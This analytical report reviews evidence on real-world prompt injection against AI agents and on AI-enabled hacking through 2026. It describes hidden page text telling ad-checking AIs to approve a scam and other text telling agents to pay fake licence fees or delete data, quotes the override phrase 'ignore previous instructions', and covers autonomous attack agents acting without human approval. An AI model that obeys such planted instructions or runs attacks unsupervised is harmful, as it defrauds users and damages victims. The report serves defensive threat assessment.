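Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. A search for known English phrases misses injections in other languages, in images, in disguised spelling or in wording nobody has catalogued. A hostile site can also show its injection only to AI agents and send a harmless page to Common Crawl.

The search method also affects which injections end up in the collection. The team found that 99 per cent of them tried to replace the AI's current task with another, but many of the phrases on its search list, such as "ignore previous instructions", are typical of that approach. An injection could instead read like ordinary documentation and tell an agent that it must pay a licence fee before it can download some software. It would need no such phrase, so the search could miss it.

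In December 2025, for example, Unit 42 reported an injection on a page that advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text told any AI system reviewing advertisements to approve the page. The page contained 24 injection attempts, some in look-alike letters from other alphabets, some in several languages, and some in code that the browser turns into readable text only after the page has loaded. The author had labelled the layers. A simple phrase search might have caught the plainest of the 24, but a more careful fraudster could have left that one out.

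### Pages with a criminal purpose

The advertisement for the glasses was clearly part of a scam, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an injection fooling an ad-checking system in actual use. Its report describes twelve more cases. One site impersonated a betting company and urged AI systems to recommend it as the only trusted source. Others tried to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 through PayPal. The list also includes a blog's request for the word "cabbage" five million times and a spa's request for only positive reviews.

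Unit 42 graded the severity of each case by what the attacker intended, because defenders have little information about which injections succeed. A hidden comment that tells an AI to delete its database is therefore rated "critical" even if no agent has ever read it. Attempts at data destruction made up 14.2 per cent of the intents Unit 42 recorded, but it published no totals, so that could mean a handful of pages or thousands.

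The security company Forcepoint published a similar collection in the same week as Google's sweep. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live sites, including one with a request for an API key (a password that programs use) and one with a command to delete what looks like a backup directory. Another site only has instructions for AI systems to credit a blogger and mention cows, and another has a request for a poem about corn. The site with the $5,000 PayPal request is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two collections would count it twice.

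Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he documents no agent that carried one out. He also argues that shared wording across several sites suggests organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95 per cent of their collection. Yet one of those templates, found on 1,018 hosts, is just an instruction for an AI to repeat a fixed phrase for ever. Repeated wording is weak evidence of organised crime, because people also copy jokes and server settings from each other.

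### The search for victims

The clearest attempt to make money was one of two campaigns against AI agents that the security company Zscaler described in mid-2026. A website posed as the documentation for a Python library and used search-engine tricks to attract agents looking for the library. Hidden text on the site gave the agents step-by-step instructions for paying a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler examined the attacker's wallet and found some payments, but none for that amount.

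Zscaler also showed the page to an agent that could browse the web and make cryptocurrency payments in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The agent paid when run with four of the 26 models tested. The page was a real attempt at fraud and the injection could work, but the only confirmed payments were made in Zscaler's test. An AI-generated summary in an incident database, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), nevertheless attributes financial losses to the campaigns, although the evidence from the wallet does not support that.

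Other reports suggest possible harm but do not establish it. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools to target AI agents. An alert from the security company Rescana cites a LinkedIn post titled "Morse Code Tricked AI Agents into Wiring $175K in Crypto". The post's title does not prove that anyone lost money, but it is a reason not to claim that nobody has.

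None of the investigations by Google, Unit 42, Forcepoint or Zscaler identifies a person who lost money or data to an injection on a web page. These investigations date from August 2026 or earlier, so they leave the last months of the year open. They also cover mainly public websites, whereas an attacker who wants to reach a particular person would probably choose another channel:

- **Email.** Outsiders cannot search private inboxes, so no comparable count exists. The published cases include laboratory work such as EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, and a test in which Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, took over an email summariser that had no safeguards.
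- **Code repositories.** The failed attack through Amazon's Q extension took this route. SC Media adds that Zscaler traced its payment scam to an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, with ten repositories linked to similar websites.
- **Social media.** Google acknowledges that people have observed injections there, but it reserved them for a separate study.

### How much silence proves

These searches found no confirmed victims. How strongly that suggests there are none depends on how likely the searches were to find a victim or an attack if there had been one.

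Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that criminals are using a certain attack, and that monitoring would catch it 20 per cent of the time. In 100 such situations, criminals use the attack in 50, and monitoring catches it in 10 of these and misses it in 40. With the 50 situations in which there is no attack to catch, that makes 90 without a report, and the attack is in use in 40 of them. A lack of reports should therefore lower the analyst's estimate only slightly, from 50 to 44 per cent. If monitoring would catch the attack 90 per cent of the time, it would miss only five of the 50, and a lack of reports should lower the estimate to 5 in 55, or 9 per cent.

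If *p* is the initial belief and *d* is the chance of detection, the belief after monitoring detects nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*), assuming that monitoring never raises a false alarm.

| Chance that monitoring would catch the attack | Belief after silence, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |

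So two people can reasonably disagree about what a lack of reported attacks means, either because they started from different beliefs or because they have different opinions of the monitoring.

More searches help only if they can catch attacks that the others miss. If five independent monitors each have a 20 per cent chance of catching an attack, at least one will catch it 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^5). If all five find nothing, a 50 per cent belief that there was an attack should fall to about 25 per cent. But Google, Forcepoint and Khodayari's team all searched for phrases like "ignore previous instructions". An injection without such a phrase could escape all three, so their agreement is little more evidence than one search would provide.

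Larger campaigns are also more likely to be detected. If a search has a 1 per cent chance of catching any one hostile page, independently of the others, it has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 300 (1 − 0.99^300). Google's failure to find many copies of the published data-theft prompts is therefore fairly strong evidence that nobody was pasting them across the public web in large numbers. It is very weak evidence about an attacker who writes one new injection for one company's AI agent, and no evidence about injections sent by email.

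Nobody has published the detection rate of these searches, so any figure for *d* is a guess. Researchers could estimate the rate by planting harmless test injections of various kinds on their own sites and counting how many a search finds. Victims are probably even harder to detect than injections. A person who receives a distorted summary may never notice the distortion, and Zscaler's research director suspects that the scammers asked for only a few dollars to avoid fraud alerts.

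## How much AI-enabled hacking has been observed?

Searches for hidden instructions on web pages have found no confirmed victims, but hackers who use AI as a tool have robbed and spied on many organisations. It is unclear how common such attacks are and how much of the work AI does. A command looks the same on a victim's network whether a person or a model wrote it. An AI developer can see the request for the command, but often not what happened after it ran.

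Estimates therefore rest on several kinds of evidence, and the organisations that publish each kind have something to gain from the result.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | What its publisher may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry from security products | Whether known malicious files reached customers' machines | Machines without the product, files nobody has recognised, and AI help that left no trace | Sales, if the product appears to stop every threat |
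| AI developers' account records | What users asked a model to do, and which commands it ran for them | Other companies' models, models on attackers' own computers, and often the outcome | A reputation for vigilance and for powerful models |
| Investigations of intrusions | Real victims, stolen data and attackers' tools | Attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers who leave no tools behind | Demand for investigators and defensive products |
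| Honeypots | How attackers treat a target that they believe is real | Attacks on carefully chosen victims, and the damage a real target would have suffered | Attention, and demand for defensive products |

### Twelve files out of 405

The lowest estimate comes from telemetry. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some link to AI and looked for them in the records of its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Only 12, or 3 per cent, had appeared on customers' machines, and between 15 and 20 had passed through the company's service for testing suspicious files.

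Unit 42 sorts the other 97 per cent into three groups. The largest is proof-of-concept and research code. Many of these programs attack only the computer they run on, or print detailed debugging messages that a real intruder would turn off. Some ransomware samples give a payment address from which nobody could recover the money, a clue that PromptLock also contained.

The second group comes from corporate security teams testing their companies' defences against AI malware that researchers have already publicised. The same file therefore arrives several times from one organisation, often during office hours. The third group is ordinary malware with AI branding, such as a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its file name. It can harm anyone who installs it, but it uses AI only in its branding, to attract victims.

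The most serious weakness of the 3 per cent figure is the age of its data. Unit 42 published the study in August 2026, but its records from customers' machines run only from December 2024 to June 2025, so they cannot include malware written later. LAMEHUG and PromptLock both became public after June 2025. Unit 42 does not say how many of its 405 samples existed by then. If only half did, the 12 found in the records would be about 6 per cent of the samples that could have appeared there.

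The percentage also depends on what researchers upload. Another 400 university prototypes would lower it to about 1.5 per cent even if criminals did nothing differently. It also doesn't measure the share of attacks, because one file can reach many victims. One of the 12, a fake recipe application with a hidden backdoor, was found at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts.

Even among the 12, the link to AI is sometimes weak. Unit 42 calls the recipe program a "trojanized AI application" but describes no role for AI in the attack. It included another file because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-branded lures. The clearest cases are versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several research teams believe was written partly with a language model. Unit 42 mentions seven versions in its text but lists eight among its files, and the total is 12 only if there are eight. Going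 by Unit 42's descriptions, none of the 12 queried a language model while running, whereas PromptLock did.

The search method could also have made the count too low. Unit 42 looked for exact file hashes, and any change to a program gives it a new hash. FunkSec's developers produced their versions within six days, so the search could easily have missed other versions. It could also have missed malware whose developers used AI but left no sign of it.

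Palo Alto Networks says its products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, and its search was unlikely to find exceptions because files that nobody had recognised as malicious would rarely have entered the collection. The study's more useful finding is that most AI-linked malware in public repositories came from researchers and testers, so counting those files as criminal activity would greatly overestimate it.

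### What banned users asked for

Hackers use AI for more than malware, and AI developers can observe uses that never produce a file for antivirus software to find. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from using Claude between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious hacking. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques.

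Most of these users wanted help with preparation. In 574 accounts (69 per cent), they used Claude to develop tools, and in 560 of those accounts the tools included malware. In nearly two thirds of the accounts, they sought help disguising files or code. They used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network, in only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent).

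Unit 42's telemetry can reveal little about AI-written malware. Users of a single developer's models worked on malware from 560 accounts within a year, while Unit 42 found 12 files. Both numbers can be right, because much of what those users wrote may never have run on a victim's machine, and any that did run may have looked like ordinary malware.

Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because these had records detailed enough to classify. The sample is therefore not representative of hackers, or even of the hackers whom Anthropic caught. The researchers also treat each account as one "actor", although one person can open several accounts and several people can share one.

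Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. A user who builds working malware can score highly without having attacked anyone. Guru and colleagues also state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

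Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Users' requests changed less than the scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Searches for user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9 per cent, while instances of tool development fell by 12 per cent, a modest shift from preparation towards live intrusion. They also conclude that the number of hackers using AI is growing, but a rising share of risky accounts in a selected group cannot establish that.

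Anthropic benefits if customers and governments believe that it polices its service well, and accounts of dangerous misuse also advertise how capable its models are. But each case also shows that its safeguards failed to stop someone at the first attempt, which is embarrassing to publish. The bigger limitation is that Anthropic can observe only its own models, so it cannot see what a hacker does after switching to a competitor's model or an open-weight one.

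### A Russian espionage operation

Some of the 6.5 per cent who used Claude to move through networks did great damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel that it found, so this proportion can't be assumed to hold for AI-enabled hacking in general.

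One of them is an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage, and its attribution agrees with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state-backed group. Most of the targets were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and the group showed a recurring interest in drone technology.

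The group used AI at every stage. Before an attack, AI gathered public information about possible targets, compiled lists of people to deceive, and set up websites and email systems for the deception. During an intrusion, it ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved between machines under the operators' direction. Afterwards, it extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer recognised it. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions behind these routines.

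Anthropic counts more than 20 targeted organisations, but some may have appeared only in the group's plans or early scouting. The thefts it describes are more informative. The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and, in another campaign, took mail records from at least eight organisations. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

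Microsoft had described one part of the operation, an attack on hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi, in July 2026. That supports Anthropic's account of the campaign, but outsiders cannot check the records of what Claude did. The case also doesn't show what the group would have achieved without AI. Russian intelligence services stole mail from governments long before language models existed, so some of these thefts would probably have succeeded anyway. AI may have made them faster or cheaper, as Anthropic argues, but the company published no measurement that separates AI's effect from the group's existing skill.

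Anthropic also describes criminals who were more opportunistic and used AI to search widely for weak systems. It suspects that several belonged to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. In other cases, the company separates what the criminals did from what they said they could do. It reports that they entered airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, but only that they "claimed" they could control electric-car chargers in people's homes.

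The same group of cases shows why the ownership of an account is unreliable evidence of who carried out an attack. The criminals stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so anyone who looked only at the account's owner would have suspected the victim.

The attackers in these hacking cases used models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines rather than its most capable models, Mythos and Fable. Tests of the newest models in simulated networks are therefore a poor guide to the minimum capability that real attackers need. Someone who has stolen a valid password and chosen a badly defended victim may need much less help from AI.

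### An exploit with an invented severity score

Google can study attacks from the victims' side because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit held by criminals that Google believes was developed with AI. The exploit was a short program that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems, but an attacker still needed a valid username and password. Several established criminals had planned to use it together in a mass attack.

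Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and turn it into an attack, although it does not believe the model was its own Gemini. Its evidence is mostly the style of the code, which had many explanatory notes like those in teaching materials, very tidy formatting, and a severity score that a model had apparently made up.

These signs are much better evidence that AI wrote the program than that AI found the flaw. A criminal could have discovered the flaw by hand, or bought it, and then asked a model to write the code. Google's argument for AI's role in the discovery is that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the software's logic, which language models are good at noticing and traditional scanning tools often miss. That makes discovery by AI plausible, but skilled people also find such mistakes.

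Google told the software's maker about the flaw and says that its intervention "may have prevented" the exploit's use. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered with its use. Google has more evidence of hostile intent than ESET had for PromptLock, because Google knew of a planned attack. But no public evidence shows that the exploit harmed anyone. SiliconANGLE called it "the first confirmed case of its kind", which presents Google's belief about how the criminals made the exploit as an established fact.

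### What Google found on the exploit_agent server

In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). It had, however, seen an attack that came close. An intruder took over an organisation's cloud servers and used AI agents there to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of other parties' credentials in less than six hours. The agents dealt with technical problems as they arose, but a person had chosen the goal and written their instructions.

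Two months later, on 16 November, Google published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, which describes exploit_agent, a system that investigators found on a server its operator had left open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system compares popular web applications before and after a security update to work out what the update fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it.

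Press coverage presented the discovery as one event, but its parts have very different support.

| Statement about exploit_agent | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone built a system to go from a software update to an attack without human approval | Observed | Investigators found the system and its configuration on the server |
| The operator had data from real victims | Observed | The stolen data was on the same server |
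| The operator was especially interested in French media, entertainment and education websites | Inferred | Records about victims on the server |
| The operator spoke Russian | Inferred | Russian comments in a configuration file |
| An exploit that the system wrote led to the theft of that data | Not established in public | The server also held other tools, including scripts for guessing passwords |
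| The system broke into many organisations | Not established in public | Google published no number of victims |

The fifth statement matters most because it determines whether we know that exploit_agent succeeded or only that it was ready to attack. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google does not explicitly connect the stolen data to any exploit from the system. The operator could have obtained the data by guessing passwords. A comment in the configuration file also describes the AI access keys as being for an exploit_agent "pilot", so the system may have been new.

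Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, made a stronger claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. She said this was the first attacker Google had identified who automated the whole process "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Google may have evidence of successful break-ins that it has not published, perhaps to protect victims. Until Google publishes it, outsiders have good reason to believe that someone deployed an autonomous attack system, but not enough information to judge how well it worked.

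The evidence about the operator is weaker still. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* warns that Russian-language comments in code are not reliable proof of where an operator comes from. Programmers copy code from each other, and an attacker can add comments in another language to mislead investigators.

Google's description of the system as "without a human in the loop" meant only that no person had to approve each attack. Somebody still built the system, connected it to several AI models and supplied the access keys. It looked for flaws that software makers had already fixed, which are easier to find than unknown ones because the update shows where to look. TechRadar's headline, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, leaves out these limits.

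Google has a commercial interest in the subject. The Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that the company presented its own product, Google AI Threat Defense, as part of the solution. This is a reason to check the wording of Google's claims, but it doesn't cast doubt on the server's existence. Google found the server only because its operator had been careless, so more cautious attackers could be running similar systems undetected.

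### The agent in Symantec's honeypot

Honeypots can catch attackers who haven't exposed themselves by mistake. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an AI service left open to the internet. In the summer of 2026, an attacker tried to use it, and Symantec captured the complete instructions for an autonomous attack agent. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. They listed about 74 tools for finding targets, breaking into them, stealing data and installing software that mines cryptocurrency.

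The agent needed a language model to plan its next steps. The attacker was trying to use someone else's, not to steal data from the honeypot. This practice, known as LLMjacking, saves money and hides the attacker from the AI company, which might otherwise close the account.

Symantec therefore has direct evidence of an attempt to steal computing power and of a plan to attack others. By CISA's test, this counts as a real attempt even though the target was a decoy. But the honeypot did not run the attacker's tools, so Symantec could not see whether the agent would have worked or whether it had found victims elsewhere. The 100,000 figure is the maximum number of actions given in the instructions, not a count of attacks.

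The honeypot also recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. These figures don't measure the number of AI attacks either, because any machine open to the internet constantly receives automated visits, many of them from search engines and researchers, and one attacker can use thousands of addresses.

Symantec found nothing new in the individual techniques. It is concerned that the agent combines them, so a less skilled criminal could give it a goal and leave it to work. That is a reasonable inference from the design, but only an attack on a real target, or a test that runs the tools, could show how often the agent reaches its goal.

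Mandiant responded to several thefts of AI access in 2026, according to Help Net Security's account of Google's November findings. Some victims faced charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and the worst losses reached $1 million. It is not clear from the bills what the criminals used the stolen access for.

### How far the gap has closed

In March 2026, Mandiant still did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI had directly caused breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. The evidence of AI-enabled hacking from the following months is much stronger and no longer depends on one company.

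On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned about ARTEX, a free system of AI agents for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors. The FBI does not sell security software, so its warning is valuable support for what Google and Anthropic report. Google has also confirmed the use of two similar systems, CAIRN and PentAGI, against live targets.

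AI may also have contributed to a much larger campaign in August 2026, which hit hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers. The campaign began four days after the flaws became public. TechRadar cites GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic, for both the scale and the timing. The attacker "likely" used AI to write and test exploits and to compile a list of targets, so AI's role is less well established than the number of organisations hit.

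The gap between laboratory and real attacks has largely closed for intrusions in which people direct AI agents. Agents have carried out several stages of real break-ins, and the victims have lost data. This conclusion no longer depends on GTG-1002, the disputed espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The evidence is weaker for systems that choose and carry out attacks without human approval. Exploit_agent and the agent in Symantec's honeypot show that attackers have built such systems and tried to use them, but nobody has published a case that traces a victim's loss to such a system's own exploit.

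A faster attack is also not necessarily a more successful one. Google says that current AI attack systems trade stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to detect. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones did not penalise this weakness.

AI-written malware reached real targets earlier, but its share is harder to measure. FunkSec was on customers' machines in the first half of 2025. Google's May report describes two more programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained harmless code, written by a language model, that disguised their purpose. Investigators noticed because comments in CANFAIL described some of its code as unused, and LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. AI-written malware is much harder to identify when hackers remove such traces, so the known cases are probably a small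 part of the total.

Malware that queries an AI model while it runs still appears rare. LAMEHUG is one example from a real operation. Google also examined PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini and gets back instructions on where to tap. The analysis shows what the program can do, but not how many phones it reached. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it and found no copies in its app store.

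This kind of malware might spread more slowly than AI-directed intrusion because a program that depends on a commercial model has to carry or fetch an access key, and defenders who find the program can have the key cancelled. An intruder using AI can keep the model on a separate computer and send the victim's machine only ordinary commands.

The reported campaign against 400 Latin American banks remains unverified. It should not count as an observed attack, let alone 400, until an investigator publishes evidence or some of the banks confirm it.

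None of these sources shows what share of all hacking involves AI. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025, but a single month can be unusual, and the count does not separate flaws found by AI from the rest. Counting published exploit code would be even less reliable. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online, many of them probably written by AI.

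The share also depends on what "involves AI" means. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). If asking a chatbot to translate an email counts, the share may already be close to 100 per cent, and the figure is almost useless to defenders. They would learn more from knowing which parts of an attack AI carried out and whether it made the attack more likely to succeed. Hultquist said in November that most attackers still exploit known flaws that nobody has fixed, but do so much faster and on a larger scale (Hindustan Times, *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*).

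## Which demonstrated attacks do attackers take up, and how soon?

Whether attackers take up a demonstrated attack depends on their alternatives. A criminal compares the attack's expected gain, minus the effort and the expected punishment, with that of the best alternative, which is often an ordinary attack such as phishing. An attack can work reliably in a laboratory and still go unused because an easier one pays more.

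For a web page with hidden instructions for AI agents, the calculation is roughly:

net gain = *N* × *c* × *a* × *v* − *E* − *q* × *L*

*N* is the number of agents that visit the page, *c* the share that obey, *a* the share with permissions worth abusing, and *v* the value of each success. *E* is the cost of the attacker's effort, *q* the chance of being caught, and *L* the loss if caught.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 agents visit the page, 1 per cent obey, 5 per cent of those have useful permissions, such as the ability to make payments, and each success brings in $20. The attacker makes $1,000 from 50 successes, which leaves $200 after $800 of effort. Phishing would have netted $2,200, so an attacker seeking profit would choose phishing.

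If half the agents have such permissions, the same page produces 500 successes and $10,000, for a net gain of $9,200. The same attack now earns more than four times as much as phishing because companies gave more of their agents these permissions.

| Invented scenario | Takings | Effort | Expected cost of being caught | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of agents have useful permissions | $1,000 | $800 | $0 | $200 |
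| The same, with a 10% chance of losing $5,000 | $1,000 | $800 | $500 | −$300 |
| The same as the top row, with a free tool that does most of the work | $1,000 | $100 | $0 | $900 |
| 50% of agents have useful permissions | $10,000 | $800 | $0 | $9,200 |

The injection becomes more attractive to attackers than phishing once more than 15 per cent of agents have useful permissions. If half of them do, defenders would have to cut the share of agents that obey the injection from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent to make the two equally attractive.

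A laboratory test usually measures only *c*. The other quantities depend on how companies use agents, what stolen goods sell for and how effective the police are, so a success rate alone poorly predicts whether criminals will adopt an attack. Some attackers also have motives other than money. A spy may spend heavily to get a secret that has no market price, and a hobbyist may only want recognition.

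### Attackers who guess

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that attackers prefer simple methods. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would alter a model's error. Researchers use gradients to make adversarial examples, which are inputs that look almost normal but cause the model to make mistakes. One early method adds or subtracts a tiny amount from each part of the input, whichever increases the error.

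Apruzzese and colleagues got the idea for their paper at a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then looked at three cases from practice.

A security company gave researchers data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades and still worked.

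This sample can't rule out cleverer attacks, because the experts reviewed only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A very successful adversarial example might make the detector confidently misclassify a page, and the experts would never have seen that page.

The team examined a spam filter at Facebook that has several layers. The early layers block mass attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by querying it repeatedly, and few messages reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The filter's response is also delayed and combines the results of several layers. A spammer therefore has to get past the whole system and learns little about any one model in it.

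The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to evade a detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The winning team submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team submitted first. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the time people spend thinking.

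Researchers rarely measured that time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. When the team presented its work in 2023, it was more cautious than the paper's title about whether real attackers compute gradients, saying, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

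### What has changed since

Gradients matter less in attacks on language models, because an attacker can write an injection in plain English. The argument that attackers prefer easy methods still holds, but attacking an AI system can now be one of them.

Simple evasion also remains common. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated summary of work by the security company Barracuda, describes more than a million emails in which attackers hid harmless text to get past spam filters, including AI-based ones. This technique requires no knowledge of how the model works internally.

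By contrast, no attacker is known to have used gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors, which examine traffic for signs of an attack, although the method is well publicised and many papers demonstrate it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023; draft revised March 2026) explains why an intruder would struggle to do the same. Outsiders can't see the detector's verdicts, so they can't learn from them. Many researchers alter the numbers that a detector calculates from traffic, but an intruder has to alter the traffic itself and keep the attack working. elShehaby and Matrawy also found in experiments that regular retraining on new data can weaken the attacks, even when it isn't intended as a defence.

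*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, not a new search. Successful attacks may also be missing from the evidence because they escaped the detector. Still, the practical obstacles make it plausible that few people have tried.

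### How many ordinary flaws attackers use

Ordinary software has a much longer record than AI of which flaws attackers use. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that about 6 per cent of published vulnerabilities have ever been seen exploited. The security company Tenable, in its account of the same study, reports that fewer than 5 per cent of exploits reach more than one organisation in ten.

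*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a lower figure. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and keeps its own list of exploited ones. The list gained 495 entries in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of the vulnerabilities published in those months.

The 6 per cent and the 1.4 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. Cyentia's 6 per cent is the share of all published flaws that attackers have ever used. Garrity's 1.4 per cent is the number of flaws newly found to be exploited divided by the number newly published, and some of the exploited flaws are years old. His ratio was 2.7 per cent in the second half of 2023 and has fallen because publication has grown faster than exploitation. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent, while the number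 newly found to be exploited rose by 10 per cent.

The share of flaws known to be attacked also depends on who records the attacks. VulnCheck, which runs real, vulnerable machines as decoys, recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws. CISA's catalogue included only 12 of those 61. A CISA listing is strong evidence that somebody has attacked a flaw, but we can conclude little from the lack of one.

Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each known flaw in the next 30 days. Cyentia found that a company using version 3 of EPSS could cover as much risk as it would by fixing every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more, with a sixth of the effort. The estimate covers any exploitation in the wild, so a score of 50 per cent does not mean that a particular company has a 50 per cent chance of being attacked.

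### How soon they use them

Estimates of the time from publication to exploitation range from days to months. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a median of 5.0 days between a flaw's publication and its addition to CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 8.5 days in 2024. The mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5, and is much higher than the median because a few flaws are added a very long time after publication.

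Garrity's median is 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. VulnCheck's list is much broader than CISA's and includes many flaws that attackers took up late. Neither median describes a typical flaw, because both leave out flaws with no known exploitation, which are the large majority.

The fall in the median delay from 120 to 80 days suggests that attackers have become faster, but figures for the first month after publication show no clear speed-up. About 200 flaws reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days of publication, which Garrity considers steady compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The share that attackers had exploited by the day of publication fell from 28.9 to 23.4 per cent. The shorter median therefore seems to come mainly from flaws that attackers start exploiting more than a month after publication. A surge in new publications could also lower the median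 without any change in attackers' speed, because recently published flaws can only have short delays.

Even so, nearly a quarter of the exploited flaws were already under attack on or before the day of publication. In those cases, criminals did not wait for a researcher to publish first.

Faster exploitation can also change which attacks criminals prefer. Raj Samani, chief scientist at Rapid7, said that attackers increasingly bypass users and attack exposed systems directly. If that trend continues, criminals may no longer judge a new attack on AI agents by whether it works better than phishing.

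### Does public exploit code speed attacks up?

Published code reduces an attacker's effort, so it should matter most for attacks that are already almost worth carrying out. In the invented example, a free tool that cuts the effort from $800 to $100 raises the net gain from $200 to $900, which is still less than the gain from phishing. But if 12 per cent of agents had useful permissions, the same tool would raise the net gain from $1,600 to $2,300, just enough to make the criminal choose this attack over phishing.

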